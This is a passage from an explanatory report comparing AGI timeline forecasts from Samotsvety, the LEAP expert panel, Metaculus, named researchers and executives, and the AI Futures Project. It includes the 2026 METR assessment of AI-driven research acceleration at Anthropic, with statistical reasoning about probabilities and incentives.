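Samotsvety warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part, and that its track record comes mostly from questions settled within 12 months. The 2022 forecasts allow a partial check for bias from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and in which many people worry about powerful AI. Five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining Samotsvety gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group. They gave it a 77% chance by 2100, which was higher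 than the whole group's figure. Five people are too few to settle much, but their answers don't suggest that the movement's influence explains the group's forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. Twenty of the industry panellists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Institute keeps the forecasts so that it can later check who was accurate.

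In the first three surveys, the experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The Institute compared pairs of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. It found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

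#### What the panel will say

An early LEAP question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the Institute first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

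A critic on an online forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. In late 2025 the Institute changed its report and announcement to give the predicted shares instead.

What the shares imply about the chance of rapid progress depends on how the panel would vote. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability that progress is rapid. Let *a* be the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it was, and *b* the share who would choose it if it wasn't. The share the forecaster should expect is:

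expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If panellists always recognise the truth, *a* is 100%, *b* is zero and an expected share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If 10% of them are wrong whichever answer is true, the same share implies a probability of about 16%. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 20%, it implies less than 8%.

Even this assumes that people reported an average. The critic imagined someone who gives a 51% chance to an unmistakable explosion in AI abilities and otherwise expects little to happen. The question did not make clear whether that person should answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely one.

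One of the report's authors defended the method by arguing that asking about the panel's later judgment lets the Institute reward good forecasts of something no official statistic measures. This supports using such questions, but not reporting the answers as probabilities of the events themselves.

The critic also disliked the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. Respondents had no slower option. The author replied, correctly, that "best matching" covers slower progress too. But labelling a demanding scenario "slow" may still have influenced respondents' idea of normal progress, much as a list of 10, 20 and 40 years seems to have done in the AI Impacts survey.

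#### The 2026 forecast

For the AGI question of April and May 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than the share of the panel who will agree. This avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities.

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A system that transformed science but remained mediocre at one office job would therefore not qualify.

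The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), or odds of 4 to 1 against, and 40% by 2050, or 3 to 2 against. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts the conditional probability at 62.5%.

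A ten-year bet made at the time of the survey would end in spring 2036. If the yearly chance is constant up to 2039, the probability by then is about 16%, or 5 to 1 against.

These products are only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Consider three experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | If so, by 2039 | Unconditional chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
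| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 20%, but the median of the experts' individual probabilities is 12.5%, which lengthens the odds from 4 to 1 to 7 to 1. Multiplying the medians would be exact if experts who were more confident of AGI always expected it sooner. That is probably true of many panellists, but an expert like A, who is sure that AGI will come but expects a long wait, is plausible. The Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking a median.

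LEAP is a three-year project, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050. Panellists have to guess how people like themselves would judge a system decades from now. Someone who expects experts to argue about AGI long after it arrives should give a later date for the panel's verdict than for AGI itself.

Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The questions and participants differed, so this does not prove that superforecasters changed their minds about AGI. LEAP provides better evidence on a related question because, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, it surveys the same people again.

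In its first survey and again nine months later, LEAP asked panellists to estimate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average forecast of the experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one.

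### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the site scores users for accuracy and tracks their records, which gives them a reason to update. This incentive is weak for AGI because Metaculus cannot give a final score until the question is settled, which is scheduled for December 2199 if AGI has not come sooner. A user who wrongly predicts 2028 can change the forecast long before then.

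The main question is when someone will publicly announce the first "general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves most of the criteria. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects;
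- solve interview-level programming problems with high accuracy.

For the Turing test and the model car, one successful demonstration is enough.

An easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 and does not require robotic skills. It involves an ordinary Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

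The median forecasts have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | General AI | Middle half of the distribution | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – | 2050 |
| About mid-2022 | mid-2057 | – | October 2042 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | – | 2028 |
| July 2023 | October 2031 | – | January 2026 |
| By December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | – |
| By February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | – |
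| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | October 2027 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – | – |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | September 2027 |

80,000 Hours reports that the 2020 forecast put general AI 50 years away. According to dates recorded by The Decoder, the forecast arrival moved more than 25 years earlier between mid-2022 and July 2023. The Decoder considers progress in language models the likely cause.

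ChatGPT cannot have caused most of that change. By 31 October 2022, a month before its release, the median for general AI had fallen 17 years, from 2057 to 2040, and the median for weakly general AI had fallen 14 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the median for general AI fell only about eight more years, and the median for weakly general AI about two. This timing can't be seen in the AI Impacts surveys, which took place in 2022 and 2023 with none in between.

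The early dates are less reliable than the later ones because only about 20 people had forecast weakly general AI at first, compared with 747 by July 2023 and about 1,800 by mid-2026. Some of the shift in dates may come from newcomers with short timelines.

The forecast date for general AI has changed much less since July 2023. By December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* put it in January 2032. A copy of the same question from no later than February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), put it in April 2030. The date then moved later, to June 2033, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows it moving earlier again in March 2026. By mid-2026, the Metaculus median was 8 November 2030, less than a year earlier than the July 2023 forecast. The expected wait had fallen from about eight years to a little over four,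 but three years of that drop were due to the passage of time.

#### Objections to the criteria

80,000 Hours complains that the main question includes robotics but no long projects. Critics also say that none of the four tests involves generality, since a company could build a system to pass each one. Defenders answer that a single system has to pass them all, without special training for each, and that such a system could probably do much else. This is a good answer only if the Turing test is hard. The MMLU exam and the programming problems are fixed sets of questions, so a developer can prepare for them, but a determined Turing test judge can ask about anything for two hours. Metaculus staff decide whether a test was well designed, so a lenient decision could bring the date forward by years.

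Some of the site's forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. Users expect the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to their forecast of September 2027 for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before they expect "general AI". Medians do not strictly add, and only 357 people forecast the 28 months, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the order would make sense if many users expect the model car to be the last requirement for general AI that is met, or if, as some critics suspect, they have not read the criteria closely.

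A few users have also forecast what the world will be like five years after AGI. They expect world output to grow by 7.4% a year and only about 40% of Americans to have jobs. They evidently expect AGI to do more than pass exams, although only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question.

#### Objections to the forecasters

One of Samotsvety's founders gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight in 2022. Metaculus users can improve their standing by making quick forecasts on many questions, and the founder guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI had studied it as much as Samotsvety's members. Metaculus also pools forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, while Samotsvety picks its members.

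80,000 Hours worries that Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI. People who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to keep returning to the question, so those who remain may be the ones who find it urgent. But people who follow AI closely also notice new results sooner. A bias towards early dates and better information would each make Metaculus forecasts earlier than those of other groups, so readers cannot tell from the date alone which is the cause.

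### Why LEAP and Metaculus disagree

LEAP's experts have a median forecast of 2050, 17 years later than Metaculus's February 2026 median of 2033. By mid-2026 the gap had grown to more than 19 years, while the gap between LEAP's superforecasters and Metaculus was 16 years. Metaculus gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour. The LEAP experts' figures imply a chance of about 17% by then, or odds of 5 to 1 against.

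The two dates are also not directly comparable. LEAP's 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, while Metaculus users spread their probability over all dates, with only about 2% after 2199. Removing LEAP's condition moves its median to about 2057 and widens the gap to roughly 27 years. LEAP's experts gave a 20% probability that the panel won't recognise AGI before 2100, and some of that may cover catastrophes that would prevent AGI, or experts never agreeing that it has arrived. Metaculus users have little reason to allow for a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to score their forecasts.

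LEAP's definition is harder to meet than Metaculus's in most respects. An AI could pass Metaculus's two-hour conversation, two written tests and model car assembly years before it outperformed excellent professionals in every office job at a reasonable cost. LEAP also requires that the AI be on sale and that most of the panel agree it meets the definition. LEAP's definition is easier in one respect, because it requires no physical skills.

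On 31 October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast was 2040 for general AI, and the median forecast of the tournament's superforecasters was 2060 for advanced AI. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same, but the tournament's was somewhat easier to meet because its list had an Atari game in place of the robot. If the two groups had held the same views, the superforecasters should have given an earlier date than Metaculus, so the difference in definitions does not explain why their date was 20 years later.

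Differences in who takes part can therefore produce a gap as large as today's, even when the definition is the same. The comparison is imperfect because only 32 to 34 superforecasters gave a date, and reciprocal scoring may have kept them close to the conventional view. It is also unclear how much of the 2022 gap persisted, because the superforecasters on LEAP answered a harder question than the one in the tournament. If the Institute gave the Metaculus criteria to a random half of the LEAP panel, it could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the definition and how much from the people.

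## What named researchers, executives and commentators have said

The people contributing to the Metaculus forecast change over time, and AI Impacts surveys different people each time. Repeated predictions by the same person are clearer evidence of a changed mind, as long as that person meant the same thing by AGI in each one.

### Before and just after ChatGPT

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has long given AGI even odds of arriving by 2028. Frontier Voices, a website that archives statements about AI, traces this forecast to 2009, but Legg's post from that December, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), gives slightly different numbers. He named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. His "expected value" was 2028, which is an average and not a median, the year by which the odds are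 even.

Shane Legg's widely quoted forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 dates from a 2011 interview, in which he also gave 2018 for a 10% chance and 2050 for 90%. At the end of that year he described his forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with a peak in 2025 and a mean of 2028. The median of that curve is about 2027, close to the widely quoted date, but the curve reaches 90% in about 2036, 14 years earlier than his interview answer.

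In 2009, Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020, at which point computing power would no longer be the obstacle to AGI. He thought machine-learning research, helped by neuroscience, would supply the missing algorithms. A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% sure that AGI would arrive within an 18-year window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed all the relevant research, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates. He admitted that he had quite likely been biased in choosing whom to ask.

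Legg told Patel in 2023 that he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*. In December 2025, he said "minimal AGI", the lowest of his three levels, was one to five years away, probably about two, according to Frontier Voices.

Legg had in effect become more optimistic by keeping his estimate of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%. A straight line between his 2011 answers for 2018 and 2028 gives AGI a 30% chance by 2023. Once 2023 had passed without AGI, 70 percentage points of probability remained, and only 20 of them fell before the end of 2028. His 2011 forecast therefore implied a 29% chance of AGI by that date, or about 5 to 2 against.

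Ajeya Cotra changed her dates openly. She forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and revised her 2020 numbers in August 2022:

| Transformative AI by | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | – | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

The odds against transformative AI by 2036 shortened from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2 to 1 three months before ChatGPT came out. The 2022 forecast is also unusual in putting 35 percentage points of probability between 2030 and 2040 but only 10 in the following decade. Someone who held it and reached 2040 without transformative AI would see only a 20% chance of it arriving in the next ten years. That makes sense if one thinks present methods will either work fairly soon or stall.

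Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 report with foreseeing the AI boom, but says its central estimate, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. By November 2026, Cotra was working at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what the evidence would mean at face value, so her statement can't be compared with a median date such as 2040.

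Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shortened his forecast after ChatGPT was released. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That month he also predicted, without much confidence, that it would take 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043. He did not give a probability for that range, so a bettor cannot convert it into odds.

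### Longer dates in 2025, shorter ones in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the forecasts of 13 people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself up to April 2026. The forecasts are for when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

| Period | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Most moved earlier, though a few, including Besiroglu, did not |
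| During 2025 | Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus moved later; only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier |

FutureSearch concedes that its definition only loosely fits what some of these people were forecasting. It also rounds the dates of the forecasts, so one from January 2026 may appear under late 2025. These problems affect the exact dates more than the direction of the changes, although a person who switched to an easier milestone would appear to have moved their forecast earlier.

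The chart leaves out most famous people in AI, because they rarely give precise dates or revise them. Like Metaculus, it probably includes too few people who think AGI is a century away. Erdil, who gave the 20% probability of an intelligence explosion cited earlier, is one of the few on it with long timelines. The people on the chart, like those in the poll of AI safety leaders, read each other's work, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence.

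Forecasters gave later dates in 2025 partly because of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 170 days. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, after nearly nine doublings. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the wait by more than a year, to less than three years.

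### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project explain their changes in unusual detail. They forecast three main milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
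- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also calls this AGI.

Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The group kept the story in 2027 because he still considered that the most likely single year. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies odds of about 4 to 1 against events moving that fast or faster.

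Lifland's median date for AGI was 2031 at the time. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its model and after evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November it was 2035. The group's new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

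AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, doubled every 5.5 months. They shortened this to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings his forecast forward by a little over six months. So a good part of his shift from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from a changed opinion about what an automated coder needs, and the rest came partly from measurements.

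The forecasts changed only slightly in August 2026. Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced a much larger revision:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2031 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
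| Start of 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
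| November 2026 | All the authors | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The last row means odds of between about 2 to 1 against and 2 to 1 on, with less than 14 months left. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, but the forecasters are campaigning for such a slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that Amodei had also called for one, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a slowdown had a 20% chance and would rule out AGI before 2028, the unconditional range would be 28–52%.

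### METR's report on Anthropic

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason for their change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. For the report, four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI.

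METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to extracts quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and guessed that the share was perhaps 80%.

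The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is much higher than the doubling in the pace of progress. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for computers to run the experiments.

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives almost the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, or odds of more than 24 to 1 against. They then tried several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

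| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

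The dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. Keeping only the runs that match the new evidence leaves a small and unusual group, and there is no settled explanation of why the rest were wrong.

Outsiders cannot check METR's strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Mother Jones, though one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

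Mother Jones reports that OpenAI later published richer data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. This is good evidence against assuming that the whole industry had doubled its speed. It matters less for the date of the first AGI, which depends on the fastest company.

Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to grade them as pass or fail. This argument weakens any forecast that infers the automation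 of all office work from test scores. It is a weaker reply to METR's findings, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures.

#### Should forecasters have changed their minds sooner?

Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI staff had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In a later post, he asks what people had expected METR to find and says they should have made many of these changes months earlier.

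That is too harsh on someone who reasonably doubted the companies' claims. Suppose a forecaster thought the claims had a 50% chance of being true, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 60% if they were true and 10% if they weren't. Their overall probability would be 35%. If METR's report then convinced them that the claims were true, they would be right to move to 60%, and the size of the jump would not mean that 35% had been a mistake.

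The criticism applies better to the AI Futures Project. Its model gave the actual speed-up less than a 4% chance, which left very little room for the companies to be right. The group made that forecast before the Opus 5.5 document came out, but did not publish a revision until after METR's report. Outsiders had a good excuse for missing the acceleration, because it became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

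Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three (2 to 1 against) if nobody slows down, Mowshowitz reports. Christiano said he had changed his mind over the previous two months because of how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and because of the evidence from METR and Anthropic. He also said that AI had moved much faster than he expected in the past.

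Christiano and Cotra are married, and Mother Jones describes people who fear an AI takeover as a small world. Even in this group, according to the magazine, most people think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

### Company executives

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his date for AGI several times since early 2025:

| Date of statement | What Hassabis said | Implied years |
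|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| May 2026 | 2029 or 2030; about ten days later, 2030 plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

The first figure comes from StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, and the December and October figures come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The first May statement comes from NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline*. The January and later May statements come from recordings of two talks, quoted in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026).

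Until January 2026, Hassabis repeated "5 to 10 years", so his predicted dates moved later as time passed. Over the next nine months, the near end of his range moved three years closer and the far end moved seven years closer. This does not seem to be because he adopted an easier definition of AGI. In January, he said AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to invent a theory like general relativity. In October, he was still proposing to test AI by training it only on knowledge from before 1912 and seeing whether it could derive that theory, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in agents.

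Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. His usual phrase for advanced AI is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, since such a system would also absorb information and act roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

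In February 2026, Amodei gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 9 to 1 on, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. With a constant chance each year, that implies a median arrival date three years away, in early 2029. Amodei expects AGI within a few years and possibly in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI about a 16% chance by almost the same deadline, though that forecast depends on the panel's verdict. If a contract could avoid relying on such a verdict, Amodei should be willing to buy it at 50 cents and a typical panellist should be willing to sell it at that price.

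#### Do executives have a reason to exaggerate?

Executives have seen unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is close. The more likely they are to make a forecast they don't believe, the less a listener should infer from it. Suppose an executive who expects AGI within three years has a 90% chance of saying so in public, and one who doesn't expect it has a 60% chance of saying so anyway. The statement is then 1.5 times as likely to come from an executive who believes it. A listener who had put the chance that the executive expected AGI within three years at 20% should raise it to about 27%, and would still have to decide whether the executive was right.

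Hassabis has acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. The urgency may therefore partly reflect that aim, although he could also sincerely believe the warnings.

Self-interest does not explain every early date. Legg published his forecast before DeepMind existed and has barely changed it since, so he did not invent it to sell the company. Mowshowitz also points out that bold short-term forecasts are a poor way to gain a reputation. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, when most people expected it to take far longer. Had he said two years, he would have risked much less embarrassment and still have looked impressive if it happened early.

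A company's spending is another clue to what its executives believe. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic has invested more cautiously than Amodei's forecasts might suggest. Amodei explains this caution by saying that a company whose revenue grows tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it buys too much computing power too early. This is a good defence only for someone who is unsure when AGI will arrive, for instance whether it will take two years or five.

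The AI Futures Project gives company researchers' forecasts a little weight. It reasons that if nobody at the leading companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be strong evidence that it won't happen, so the fact that some do think so must be at least weak evidence that it will.

Other forecasters also have a stake in their predictions. The AI Futures Project wants governments to act, and short timelines make its case more urgent. A well-known critic of AI hype would hurt their reputation by announcing that AGI was near. Executives have far more money at stake than either.

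### Researchers who expect a longer wait

Gary Marcus wrote in mid-2026 that AGI will not arrive this decade and that the field is not even close. He accepts the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January. He also accepts Hassabis's reasons for thinking AI fell short of it, which were that AI could solve existing mathematical problems but was far from coming up with a breakthrough conjecture, and that robots were well behind human bodies. Because the two share a definition, the difference between their current dates for AGI is a real disagreement. Marcus did not attach a probability to his forecast, but he has offered bets on AI, and the odds he accepts are a better guide to his confidence.

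Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured raised more technical doubts. He told NDTV that transformers, the design behind today's language models, cannot reproduce some realistic human behaviour by themselves, and that AI-generated text is diluting the supply of original training data.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has made a similar argument for years. He thinks language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan, and that making them larger will not fix this. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said the systems he had in mind would take years, if not a decade, to get working. A decade from then is 2034, which is within the range Hassabis gave in 2025. The two men disagreed more about how to reach human-level AI than about when. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company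 that builds the kind of system he recommends, so he now has a commercial interest in that approach.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents could not yet learn continually from experience or use a computer reliably, and he expected solving these problems to take years of ordinary work. He described his timelines as five to ten times longer than those common among AI enthusiasts in San Francisco, but still optimistic compared with people who dismiss AI.

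Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, because agents were changing the job so quickly. Early in 2026, he said that coding agents had begun to work properly in December. He changed his mind about coding quickly, but he did not give a new date for AGI in these remarks, and he may still think that continual learning will take years.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether AI's capabilities are the right thing to watch. As of November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they argue that its effects will arrive only as quickly as people and organisations can change how they work. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI does very well, and open-ended tasks, where it does much worse. They take the automation of AI research seriously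 but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

Their argument is mainly about the effects of AI and does not imply a particular date for AGI. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks matters more for the date. METR's main measurement covers well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving at open-ended ones.

### Changing milestones and selective headlines

The people in this section have forecast transformative AI, automated coders, a "country of geniuses" and superintelligence, often under headlines about AGI. Superintelligence would also count as AGI, so Christiano's chance of AGI within a year must be at least the one in three he gives superintelligence under the same conditions. Cotra's 2040 date for transformative AI doesn't set a minimum for AGI, because AI could transform the economy before matching people at everything, or match them without changing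 the economy much for years.

Companies may also have reasons to prefer one milestone to another. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Hassabis in January 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered AGI poorly defined and wished everyone could agree that it had already "whooshed by". Hassabis replied that AGI should not become a marketing term. In 2009, Legg had predicted the opposite problem, that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived even after it had.

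In January 2026, the AI Futures Project explained that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Journalists had compared the year in the scenario's title with the group's newer median dates, which made the change look larger than it was. The group caused a similar problem with its November headline, which said the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027", although the group gave AGI before 2028 only a 35–65% chance.

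News outlets also prefer to report changed forecasts and early dates. Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 made headlines in 2023 as a prediction of AGI "in just 5 years", although he had been repeating it since 2011. In April 2024, Elon Musk said AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years. NDTV was still quoting this in 2026, after the two years had passed, as a sign that AGI might be imminent.

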